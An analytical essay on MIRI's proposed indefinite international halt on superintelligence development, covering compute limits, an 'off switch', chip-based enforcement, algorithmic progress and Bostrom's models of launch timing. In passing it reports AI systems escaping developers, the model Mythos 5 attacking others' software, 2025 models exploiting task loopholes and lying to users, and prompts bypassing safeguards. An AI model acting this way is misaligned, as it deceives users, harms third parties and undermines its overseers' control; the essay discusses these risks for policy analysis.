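The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, three times the ceiling, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about $5 \times 10^{24}$. Scher and colleagues describe models of this size as only near the frontier in 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, developers had trained about 30 models with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP by then, the first of them GPT-4. The ceiling is therefore less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, which it released in early 2023. Ten thousand H100s running at full capacity for a hundred days would use about 86 times the limit. No company could stay within the limit and train a successor to any leading model of 2026 by present methods.

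The same ceiling allows more capable models each year, because the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has historically fallen about threefold a year. If that rate held from mid-2025 to the end of 2026, a training run at the ceiling would now roughly match a mid-2025 run that used five times as much computation, which is about the scale of gpt-oss-120B. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it.

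### The off switch

Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its governance research recommends that, if a halt is not politically feasible, governments should first build an "off switch". Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use the term for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let governments halt dangerous AI work on demand. The US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states might use it. It could also let them stop only some activities, or stop for a short time.

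A halt could develop in stages. Governments might first deal with an emergency, such as an AI that has escaped its developers, then pause for months or years and use that time to set up a moratorium lasting years or longer. Barnett and Scher had no detailed design for this. One of their open questions is whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could legally do it.

The proposal should appeal even to people who doubt that a halt is necessary. Someone who thinks today's AI is safe can still want governments to be able to stop a dangerous project, whether the danger comes from the AI or from terrorists using it. Barnett and Scher say that giving governments this ability should be uncontroversial.

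Building an off switch may prove more controversial than MIRI expects. Most of the intrusion in a halt comes from registering chips, admitting foreign inspectors to data centres and passing laws to shut companies down, and an effective off switch needs much of that in place before anyone uses it. Until then, governments would not have to give up AI progress, but they would still have to let rivals look inside their computing facilities.

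An off switch also requires somebody to know when to use it. Barnett and Scher accept that a false alarm would be harmful and that using the switch too late would mean "humanity loses". MIRI wants a halt now mainly because nobody can tell where the danger begins, which is also a reason to doubt that governments would use an off switch in time. MIRI considers an off switch better than having no way to stop, but not an adequate substitute for a halt.

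Barnett and Scher compare their preferred path, an off switch followed by a halt, with three others: an American project that races to superintelligence, light regulation of private companies, and a stand-off in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI work. They rate each of the three as high-risk for at least one catastrophe, such as war or loss of control to AI. They rate their own path as low for every risk except locking in bad rulers or values, which they rate medium. They also list "Not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks, since a halt alone would not enable anyone to build superintelligence safely.

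### Why MIRI says now

Nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit abilities directly, but they chose to limit FLOP instead because governments can measure it. They argue that if there is a danger threshold ahead and crossing it may be irreversible, the limit should be well below where the threshold might be.

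This argument alone would also have justified stopping AI in 2015, when nobody knew where the danger began either, and few people think governments should have done that. It is persuasive only alongside evidence that AI may be close to the point where the danger begins. The incidents of 2026 supply some of that evidence, though they fall well short of showing an AI that could defeat humanity.

Scher and colleagues also argue that a halt gets much harder to enforce once somebody has trained a dangerous model. Inspectors can find the thousands of chips that a large training run occupies, but people can copy a finished model and run a copy on far less hardware. Governments would then have to monitor how people use AI as well as how companies train it, which would require more intrusive controls in more places.

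This may already have happened to some extent. The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, its drafters thought it was not obvious that those models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They also noted that some large technology companies said AI wrote a substantial part of their code, and that share has since grown. Mythos 5 was a finished model when it attacked strangers' software in July 2026, so the draft's limits on training would not have prevented the attack. An agreement signed now would probably need the rules on AI use that the 2025 draft was meant to avoid.

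Delay also makes hidden projects easier. If methods keep improving at their historical rate, forbidden work that needed 16 chips when Scher and colleagues wrote would need fewer than two chips two years later. They thought large secret government AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build some once they understood the stakes.

Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to act only after a "warning shot", a frightening but survivable disaster. On this view, a treaty signed without one would not last, because voters and companies would resent its burdens. MIRI accepts part of this and lists a crisis or near miss among the events that might persuade governments. But Barnett and Scher point out that a warning shot helps only if humanity survives it, and that evidence often persuades some people but not others.

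A disaster might also push policy in the wrong direction. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, so they might never prove that AI had helped someone design the next pandemic virus. Governments would probably respond by funding more use of AI to speed up vaccine development. After a serious cyberattack, companies would offer AI systems to defend against AI-driven attacks.

No catastrophe occurred in 2026, but the incidents with OpenAI's agents and Mythos 5 tested on a small scale whether warnings lead to action. AISI tightened its controls, but developers went on releasing stronger models. This supports MIRI's doubt that a warning automatically produces a response. It gives less support to the demand for an immediate halt, since governments that ignore warnings are even less likely to act without one. Laws and inspectors should therefore be ready before a disaster, which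 is the case for the off switch.

Some people accept the need to stop but think a pause would be worth more later. Researchers could learn more about dangerous AI by studying systems close to it, and more capable AIs might do part of the research. If politics permits a stop of only three years, people would learn much more by stopping just before superintelligence than by stopping now.

Scher and colleagues reply that nobody could tell when those last years had begun, and that by then governments would have to control the use of dangerous models as well as their training. The objection is strong against a fixed-length pause but much weaker against MIRI's halt, which has no fixed length to use up. People who doubt that governments could maintain a halt for long have more reason to save it for the last years, so the disagreement is partly about how long a halt could last.

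If factories kept making chips and researchers kept finding better methods while nobody trained a large model, the first developer to start again could jump several generations at once. People who expect AI to improve gradually should worry most about this, because the jump would skip the gradual progress during which they hope engineers will find and fix faults.

The draft tries to stop both from accumulating. It limits research into better training methods and better chips, and the Executive Council could cap annual chip production at a level that replaces worn-out chips and allows modest growth. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments set up a globally monitored development project before lifting the restrictions. Such a project could move in small steps.

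These measures could work if the halt ended as planned, but they would do much less if it collapsed. The cap is optional and needs the agreement of both the US and China, and the existing chips would all remain. A hundred thousand of them could complete a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling, in under two weeks. Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of existing chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they thought governments could track the chips, and because existing AI is useful.

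### Why MIRI says everywhere

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These figures measure how long others would need to reach the current frontier, and nobody knows how far superintelligence lies beyond it. A halt in one country would therefore change who built superintelligence first more than when it was built, and it would take the most cautious developers out of the race.

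In a summary of its governance research, MIRI mentions that the US might use a domestic pause as leverage for a global one, though it considers an international pause safer and easier to achieve politically.

The one-try claim sets an unusually high standard for a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and historians of arms control generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states down. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. On MIRI's premises, a ban on superintelligence would fail completely the first time anyone built one.

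One objection to a halt, which MIRI discusses in a post on non-participating countries, is that some countries would refuse to join. Companies outside the agreement could undercut those inside it, leading researchers could move abroad, and members could hide forbidden work in countries that inspectors cannot enter. Early members would also bear most of the cost of monitoring everyone else, which would discourage small countries from joining.

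Its answer relies mainly on chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. A coalition that included the US, China and their close allies could refuse to supply anyone else, and the chips outsiders already owned would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computers for permitted work, while those that stayed out would face trade restrictions and, if they pursued superintelligence, sabotage.

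MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with countries that pursue forbidden technology. North Korea is a weak example, because it got nuclear weapons despite the sanctions. But AI chips seem easier to withhold than nuclear materials, since so few companies can make them, and MIRI's argument is fairly convincing for small or poor countries.

Military force would be a much less effective way to enforce the agreement against China or the United States. The draft cites operations against Iraq and Iran as examples of preventing weapons by force, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Bombing an American or Chinese data centre would be far more dangerous. The agreement would hold between the two countries only while each government believed that its own superintelligence project would endanger its own people. The treaty depends on persuading both governments of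 MIRI's argument, or at least that the risk is serious. Inspections could then reassure each side that the other was not cheating.

**It would give governments too much power.** The draft would let officials interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in companies. Two governments would control the Executive Council. Since 1946, US law has treated knowledge about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment of discovery, even when it is discovered privately, but American courts have never settled whether the government may do this. In 1979 the government took a magazine to court over its plan to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide.

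Scher and colleagues concede that parts of the agreement "could be misused for authoritarian abuse", but argue that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Barnett and Scher add that a treaty with the same obligations for every member is less dangerous than a halt imposed by one country that had already won the race.

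The comparison with a handful of people in control does not fit MIRI's position well, because MIRI expects that nobody could control a superintelligence built by present methods. It better suits readers who think alignment will probably succeed. For readers who accept MIRI's premises, the risk of extinction matters more than either danger.

An early halt would also be easier to reconcile with civil liberties than a late one. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and the 16-chip limit they propose would leave nearly all households unaffected. If better methods made home computers capable of dangerous training, governments would have to monitor those as well. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be possible and say it would be morally undesirable.

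### How far governments are from a halt

Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* on 24 September that the US and China had just held their first AI dialogue, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. At the White House that day, President Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

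Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that by the end of Xi's visit, the two governments had agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's state news agency described them more modestly as an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

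Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, though Washington had tightened limits on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes them as still far apart on global AI rules.

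The most specific promise came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Eight days later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

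MIRI's own plan for reaching an agreement includes small steps like these. In its first stage, both countries would promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips and research at home. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs, before negotiating limits that each could verify. The incident channel resembles an early part of this plan. The promise about military decisions does not limit how powerful an AI anyone may train, so it does little to prepare for a halt.

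Support for a ban has grown outside the two governments. Scher and colleagues note in the 2026 version of their paper that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). It would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules were in place (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). The permanent ban goes further than MIRI's proposed halt, because MIRI wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually.

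## What "indefinite" means and how long a halt could last

Four kinds of proposal often get mixed up in the debate over stopping AI:

- A fixed-term pause ends after a set time. The open letter of March 2023 asked for one of at least six months.
- A conditional halt ends when something becomes true, such as researchers learning how to align a superintelligence.
- An open-ended halt has no end date. It continues until the governments behind it decide to lift it.
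- A permanent ban, like the one in Sanders's bill, never ends, whatever researchers learn.

MIRI wants a halt that lasts until a condition is met. The halt would have no fixed end date, because nobody can predict when the discovery needed to meet that condition will be made. MIRI asked for such a halt in its January 2024 update. Scher and colleagues likewise gave their draft agreement "unlimited duration", but explained that they want it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades.

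MIRI rejects a permanent ban. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No". They think researchers would probably find much cheaper ways to build AI eventually, or somebody would get around the ban. In *Resources for Chapter 13*, they describe the time a ban could provide as "ultimately finite". They also don't want a ban to last forever. They guess that keeping humanity at its present level permanently would take draconian control over what people think and do, and they want humanity's descendants to be free to explore the stars. They say the world will need an "off-ramp", an alternative to monitoring AI forever, and they would prefer to make humans smarter.

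MIRI could have asked for a long fixed term instead of an indefinite halt. Scher and colleagues think that a stop of about five years might cut the risk substantially but might also be too short, because experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is. Governments could end a long halt early. They would also want years to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, even if someone solved alignment quickly.

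Ending a halt early may be harder than this suggests. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) warns that a moratorium could become permanent without anyone choosing that. He compares it to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but balks at the edge every time. Leaders might decide "not today" whenever the question came up, and their successors might find new reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks this risk is greatest under a tightly enforced global agreement, because there would be no AI development elsewhere to pressure leaders into ending the halt.

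Bostrom worries that a halt would last too long, while MIRI worries that it would not last long enough. Both could be right about different halts, since cautious officials could prolong a halt that worked well, but no official could sustain one that people had learned to evade.

### What wears a halt down

Algorithmic progress would steadily weaken a halt, because each year it reduces the computation needed for a given AI ability. Scher and colleagues' *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a 2024 estimate that this computation falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. Inspectors would therefore have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips to keep the same control.

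Newer estimates are higher but very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used models' estimated abilities, training computation and release dates to reach a central estimate of about sixfold a year. Results across three families of models ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold. The central estimate rose to about ninefold when the analysis included only models with the most efficient methods of their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, gives a range of two to sixfold, from a 2024 study.

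These figures measure computation, not the price of using AI, which also reflects cheaper chips and competition between companies. They also describe a period when thousands of researchers published freely and had enormous computers to experiment on. A halt that worked would take away most of those advantages, so methods should improve more slowly, though nobody knows how much more slowly.

**Sudden advances.** Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. If someone made another advance of that size during a halt, about two H100s could do work that previously took 16.

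*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a much larger figure, estimating that in a training run of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP the transformer was 352 times as efficient as the LSTM, the older design it replaced. On a logarithmic scale, this change accounted for 72 per cent of the measured gains. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The two estimates for the transformer differ by a factor of almost fifty, so any single yearly rate is somewhat uncertain.

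If most progress comes in a few leaps, a halt could hold steady for years and then lose most of its safety margin at once. Scher and colleagues worry about this because steady progress would give inspectors warning. The same research also gives some grounds for hope, because the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Researchers limited to small runs might overlook the next major design even if they had already thought of it.

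The draft agreement mostly controls large training runs, and some future AI might not need them. People learn from far less data than today's models do, which suggests much more efficient methods exist. Scher and colleagues also mention other kinds of AI, including systems modelled on the brain and older approaches in which programmers write explicit rules. The technical body could extend the restrictions to such work, but a few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to do it, and inspectors would struggle to find them.

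Existing models might also improve without further training. Since OpenAI's o-series began in 2024, developers have got better answers by letting models do more computation on each question. A new way of prompting might also make an old model much more capable. The draft's definition of training methods excludes prompting, though the technical body would look for such improvements when it tested models.

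Secret projects would become harder to detect each year, because better methods would let them use fewer chips. Intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, and Scher and colleagues think they could probably find one with 10,000. The researchers are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

The draft offers whistleblowers asylum and allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country. But each of these inspections needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block inspections of its own sites. Each would have to rely on its own spies to catch the other cheating. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders who suspected a secret project might consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves, so a halt could end even if nobody had cheated.

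The research that might end the halt safely could also cut it short. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that studying the insides of current models might one day let engineers craft AIs instead of growing them. But they expect researchers to reach a partial understanding long before a full one, enough to build much more efficient AIs but not to align them.

This is a serious problem for MIRI's proposal, because a halt is useful only if somebody uses the time to learn. Governments could keep some of the research secret and restrict it to supervised teams, but secrecy would slow the research and make it harder for outsiders to check. The underlying prediction could also be wrong, since some findings might help people detect deception in an AI without making AIs cheaper to train.

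### How long until home computers matter

A rough calculation shows how quickly algorithmic progress could undo the draft's limit on unmonitored chips. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit of 16 H100s equals between 48 and 160 of them. If methods improve by a factor of $g$ each year, and $N$ is the number of home computers that match 16 H100s, then the limit would have to fall to a single home computer after

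$$t = \frac{\ln N}{\ln g}\ \text{years}.$$

| Yearly improvement in methods | Years until the limit is one home computer |
|---|---|
| 6× | 2.2 to 2.8 |
| 3× | 3.5 to 4.6 |
| 1.5× | 9.5 to 12.5 |
| 1.15× | 28 to 36 |

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. In four years, a home computer could do the work that takes 16 H100s today, a level that Scher and colleagues regard as probably safe for small private projects. That would not mean that anyone could build a superintelligence at home. But once home computers pass that level, governments could keep the same margin of safety only by monitoring them, which Scher and colleagues oppose.

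Some of the simplifications make the times too short, such as ignoring that home computers have less memory than AI chips, which makes large models harder to train on them. The calculation also assumes that home computers stay as they are, which makes the times too long, because the computation a dollar buys has been growing by about 1.3 times a year. If that continued while methods improved by 1.5 times a year, the limit would reach one home computer in 5.8 to 7.6 years. The draft would restrict research into better AI chips partly for this reason.

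The transformer's smaller advantage in small runs does not make home computers much safer than the table implies, because someone patient could use one for a much larger run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that for a run of $10^{16}$ FLOP, methods may have improved only about twentyfold over ten years, less than hardware did. A home computer can do that much computation in under two minutes. Running at full speed for a year, it could do between $3 \times 10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP, close to the size of run for which the transformer's estimated advantage was 352-fold.

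Governments could also tighten the limit over time. Scher and colleagues say it might have to drop to 8 H100s. Halving the limit would offset less than eight months of progress at a rate of threefold a year, or about 20 months at 1.5-fold a year.

The table suggests that the length of a halt depends more on controlling research than on counting chips. Slowing the improvement from 3 times to 1.5 times a year would add six to eight years. To last thirty years without monitoring home computers, a halt would have to hold the improvement to 14 to 18 per cent a year. MIRI thinks a halt may need to last for decades, which would require a research ban that stops almost all progress. The ban has the least precedent of any part of MIRI's proposal and intrudes most on what people may study and publish.

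### The cost of waiting

During a halt that lasted decades, people would also go on dying of causes that an aligned superintelligence might prevent. The blog Planned Obsolescence discussed this objection to a halt after early calls for a moratorium. Its author still wanted AI development to go a lot slower, but thought the objection should be considered fully.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people take the danger of AI seriously, so he is an unexpected critic of a long halt. He argues that building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like playing Russian roulette.

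His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that an aligned superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose yearly risk of death would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability $x$, it raises average life expectancy when

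$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would fall to 33 per cent.

This model tells against a permanent ban, which MIRI also opposes. Bostrom's second model is a better test of MIRI's proposal because it lets the risk fall while people wait. The chance of catastrophe starts at $p_0$ and safety research reduces it at a steady rate $r$. People meanwhile die at a yearly rate $m_0 = 1/40$, which would drop to $m_1 = 1/1400$ after a successful launch. The best time to launch is

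$$t^{*} = \frac{1}{r} \ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right),$$

or at once if this comes out negative. It gives the following delays for two speeds of safety research:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls by 10% of its value a year | Risk falls by 2% of its value a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | 8 months | Launch now |
| 50% | 9 years | Launch now |
| 95% | 15 years | 28 years |

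Waiting is worthwhile only if research reduces the risk fast enough to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 2 per cent of its value a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, because too many people would die before the risk had fallen much. At the high risk that MIRI expects, the best choice is to wait for decades. Someone who agrees with Bostrom about what matters could therefore still agree with MIRI about what to do.

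Bostrom also tried versions in which people care less about distant years, value a better life more or dislike gambling with their lives. These changed the best delays but not the general pattern. Another version reflects the argument for saving a pause until late by assuming that research goes fastest once developers have a dangerous system to study. It usually favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years. MIRI's objection that nobody could recognise that point applies to this version.

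The assumption that shortens the delays most is that only the interests of people alive now count. Bostrom leaves future generations for another paper. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, the user habryka objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. This is a little unfair, because in the model the gamble is never worth taking when the chance of success is below about 3 per cent. But the model gives no weight to the loss of everyone who might be born in the future.

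Another commenter, Jan Kulveit, pointed out that living people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and that many want their children to be happy and the world to go on. Bostrom answered that people also want their parents to live, which favours a shorter wait, and that governments already put the living far ahead of distant generations. He also said he would not endorse this way of valuing lives all things considered, and saw it as one part of a more complicated view.

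The old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch in Bostrom's model, but they may not want one. Olle Häggström, who was 58 when he wrote *full speed ahead*, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He calls the case for speeding up, under present circumstances, abhorrent.

*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives MIRI's reply to the concern that delay would cost lives. They say it would, except that a superintelligence built now "kills exactly the same people". They want the world to put more effort into ordinary medical research, use narrow AI to help with it, and preserve the brains of the dying in the hope that later medicine can revive them. They add that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

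The reply is decisive for someone nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone. It is much weaker for someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, because a superintelligence would then probably save people who would otherwise die during a halt. Ordinary medicine has not come close to defeating ageing, and almost nobody has signed up for brain preservation. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that current technology for preserving brains works, but he sees formidable social obstacles to its use.

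MIRI and Bostrom agree that better medicine would reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that treatments would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year delay would harm existing people less than a 10-year delay would now. Supporters of a long halt therefore have a strong reason to fund research on ageing, apart from its other benefits.

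Delay also carries risks when future generations are counted. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, notes that a good superintelligence could protect humanity from other threats, such as engineered viruses, and that those threats would continue during a delay. Waiting lowers the total risk of extinction only while the danger from AI is high compared with the others. If another year of research would cut the risk from AI from 10 to 9 per cent, the year would be worth waiting unless all other threats together carried a yearly risk of more than about 1 per cent. If research stalled, even small risks from other sources would eventually make further waiting more dangerous than going ahead.

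### How the agreement could end

A conditional halt should end when its condition is met, but the draft agreement does not provide for this. Its articles on duration and revision include no condition that would lift the restrictions. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions, but only in their commentary. Legally, the halt would be open-ended and would last until the United States and China agreed to end it.

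They could do this by amending the agreement. Only the Executive Council could propose an amendment, and it would take effect once all Council members agreed. Other countries could recommend changes, but the Council would not have to adopt them. All the members would meet every three years to review how the agreement was working. Between reviews, the technical body could change details such as the FLOP limits, though either country could veto the change.

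The veto would stop one impatient government from loosening the rules, as Scher and colleagues intended. But it would also let one government block the stricter rules that the halt would need as AI methods improve. If methods improved threefold a year, the computation needed for the same result would fall 27-fold in the three years between reviews, and one H100 could do more than 16 could before. A government that wanted the halt to fail could veto every tightening and wait.

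A country could also withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its "supreme interests". The Chemical Weapons Convention sets the same condition but requires only 90 days' notice. During the 12 months, the departing country would have to hand over or disable all its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making more. After it left, the remaining members could still sabotage or attack any superintelligence project there.

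A small country might accept these terms because it would have little choice. The United States and China seem very unlikely to, since a government that had decided to race would want to keep its chips, and only the other superpower could try to take them. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. Each side could install switches that let it permanently shut down the other's chips, or chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. These safeguards would make withdrawal much less tempting, but each government would have to trust its rivals with the power to turn off its chips.

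Earlier treaties show that "unlimited duration" is little guarantee that a treaty will last. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, with no end date. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer abide by the treaty either. The United States had been a formal member for 32 years, long enough to cover the decades MIRI has in mind. But a government leaving the missile treaty had to build missiles before it gained anything, while one leaving an AI agreement with its chips intact could start training within days.

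## What would count as enough understanding

Since 2023, MIRI has given several different conditions for ending the halt. Researchers might meet the loosest within a few years, but the strictest could take generations.

### What MIRI has asked for

In his March 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky demanded an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium but gave no condition for ending it. Later that year, in a written statement to a Senate forum, Bourgon made scientific consensus the condition. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI did not mention consensus but wanted the halt to last until humanity's "state of knowledge and justified confidence about its understanding" had drastically changed, and until developers could keep the systems away from malicious or incautious people.

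MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) uses much looser wording, saying the halt should be long enough for the world to find "some realistic path forward", which need not involve aligning AI at all. *The Problem* returns to requiring a consensus. It says nobody should build superintelligence "at minimum until a scientific consensus exists" that people can do so without destroying themselves, and that progress should stop until superintelligence "can be made alignable".

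Barnett and Scher would lift the halt once humanity had "justified confidence" that advanced AI development would not cause a catastrophe. The catastrophes they list include AI takeover, terrorism, war between great powers and a lasting authoritarian regime, so the condition covers much more than alignment.

The commentary on the draft agreement has the longest list of conditions, none of them binding. Scher and colleagues write that these "may include" a strong alignment field with "a years-long track record" of solving problems, an established consensus that its methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and spread, and a globally monitored project that develops AI cautiously. World leaders might also want to deal first with unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability.

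Yudkowsky and Soares use a different kind of standard in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of their book's online supplement. They want researchers to learn to build "truly aligned and stable" superintelligences instead of growing them.

MIRI's most recent statements are short. On its "About" page, MIRI asks for a stop until "the alignment problem has been solved". On its home page in August 2026, it called for delaying superintelligence "for as long as necessary", which hardly specifies a condition for ending the halt. In a May 2026 post, MIRI (2026) warned of catastrophe if anyone built superhuman AI "using present methods", so different methods might change its answer. Bourgon told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the draft agreement was a way to prevent the technology "until we can create it safely", according to openparliament.ca.

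These texts contain five kinds of condition:

- **Knowledge.** People understand AI systems well enough to align them.
- **Confidence.** They have good reasons to think that their understanding is correct.
- **Agreement.** Experts in general accept those reasons.
- **Security.** Thieves, terrorists and careless developers cannot get hold of the systems.
- **Social questions.** Governments have dealt with problems such as mass unemployment.

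| Text | Knowledge | Confidence | Agreement | Security | Social questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate statement, 2023 | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Strategy update, January 2024 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| *The Problem* | Enough to make AI alignable | – | Yes, "at minimum" | – | – |
| Barnett and Scher, 2025 | Yes | Yes | – | Implied | Partly implied |
| Draft agreement, 2025 | – | From a long record | Yes | Yes | Optional |
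| Book's supplement | Enough to build and not grow | – | – | – | – |
| "About" page | Enough to solve alignment | – | – | – | – |

### Where the texts disagree

The book and the draft agreement would differ most if researchers spent fifteen years making AIs behave well while still growing them and without being able to read the weights. If a consensus formed around that long record, Scher and colleagues' conditions on alignment would hold, but Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably still refuse to go ahead.

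Medicine relies on records of this kind. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still argue about how the drugs remove consciousness. Patients accept them because doctors have given them many millions of times and know how often they go wrong. Doctors could learn this only because each failure harmed just one patient. If the one-try claim is true, nobody can collect a record of the failures that matter most in alignment. On MIRI's own premises, a good record is therefore not enough, and the book's standard fits MIRI's argument better than the treaty's does. Governments may still prefer the treaty's standard, since officials can recognise a good record more easily than they can judge whether researchers understand a system.

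The record would also depend on what researchers were allowed to study. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have failed at much easier problems than aligning a superintelligence. In 2025, users could still write prompts that bypassed a model's safeguards, and models exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to users. Solving these problems would be a respectable start, but under the draft's limit on training runs, researchers would have solved them only in fairly weak AIs.

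The monitored project could add to the record by building a series of systems, each slightly stronger than the last. Barnett and Scher don't settle the conditions under which such a project might run during the moratorium. They expect more AI activities to be permitted as understanding improves. Governments would lift a halt on these terms gradually, through many smaller decisions.

MIRI's phrase "at minimum" makes consensus necessary but leaves open whether it is sufficient. None of the texts explains how much agreement amounts to a consensus, or whose agreement counts. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, in which 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. A government that wanted to proceed could describe the other 62 per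 cent as a majority who thought the danger small, although even a 9 per cent chance of extinction would not be safe.

Security matters even if alignment succeeds, because an AI that reliably did what its operator wanted would be extremely dangerous in the hands of a terrorist. MIRI's word "incautious" covers a different case, in which a developer obtains the systems but skips the expensive steps that make them safe.

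The social questions are the most doubtful part of the list. Governments have never permanently settled unemployment or the concentration of power, and a rule that they must do so first could turn a conditional halt into a permanent one. Conditions also lengthen a halt when people work on all of them at once. Suppose that each condition has the same chance of coming true every year, with an average wait of 15 years, and that progress on one does not affect the others. The average wait for all four of the draft's main conditions is then

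$$15 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}\right) \approx 31\ \text{years}.$$

Adding the four social problems that Scher and colleagues mention would raise the estimate to about 41 years. Meeting some conditions would help meet others, since better knowledge makes agreement easier, so the real increase should be smaller. It would still be a reason for governments to keep the list of conditions short.

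MIRI's lists do not include public approval, which is a condition in the late-2025 statement calling for a prohibition. That statement came from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its condition would let the public refuse superintelligence for reasons unrelated to safety. MIRI's conditions would not directly give people that choice, though voters might exercise it through their governments.

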